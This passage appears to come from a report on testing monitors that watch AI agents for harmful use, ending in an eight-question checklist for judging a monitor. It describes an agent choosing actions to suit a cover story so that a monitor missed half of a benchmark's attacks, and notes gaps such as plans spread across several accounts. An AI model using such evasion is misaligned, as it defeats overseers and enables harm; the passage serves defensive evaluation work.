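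The attacker in this test could not change the agent's actions because they were already recorded. The same paper cites SLEIGHT-Bench (2026), in which the misbehaving agent chose actions to suit its cover story. At a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 did not catch 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in any of ten trials. A convincing test therefore has to let the attacker start again with different actions after each alert. Testers should report how many attempts the attacker needed, because a provider can make each attempt harder by banning accounts.

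Plans spread over several accounts need their own planted cases, including some in which the accounts use different payment cards and devices, because neither Isak and Dressman nor the October benchmark tested such plans.

A monitor is hardest to test on harms that nobody has listed. DecompBench's tasks are all in English and cover eight categories of harm, with audit tampering and financial crime making up nearly half of the tasks. Testers can imitate an unlisted harm in two ways, though both still depend on someone imagining the harm. They can have one team write the monitor's component lists and another team, which has not read them, write the attacks. They can also remove one attack from the lists and check whether any other part of the system detects it.

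### A checklist for judging someone else's monitor

1. What share of all agent actions does the monitor receive, for each tool and type of customer, and who checked this against a separate count?
2. Did the developers fix the threshold before scoring, and what false positive rate did they then measure on new data?
3. Who labelled the test cases, and how often did an independent human agree on the harmful ones?
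4. How many harmless users were in the test, how many did jobs that resemble the harm, and what was the false positive rate for those jobs?
5. How many cases below the threshold did people review, and how many of those were harmful?
6. Of the attacks planted in live traffic, how many did the provider stop in time, and at which stage did the others escape?
7. Could the attackers in the test change their actions after an alert, use several accounts, or pursue a harm that the monitor's designers had not listed?
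8. Who can see the failures, and can that person require the provider to fix them?
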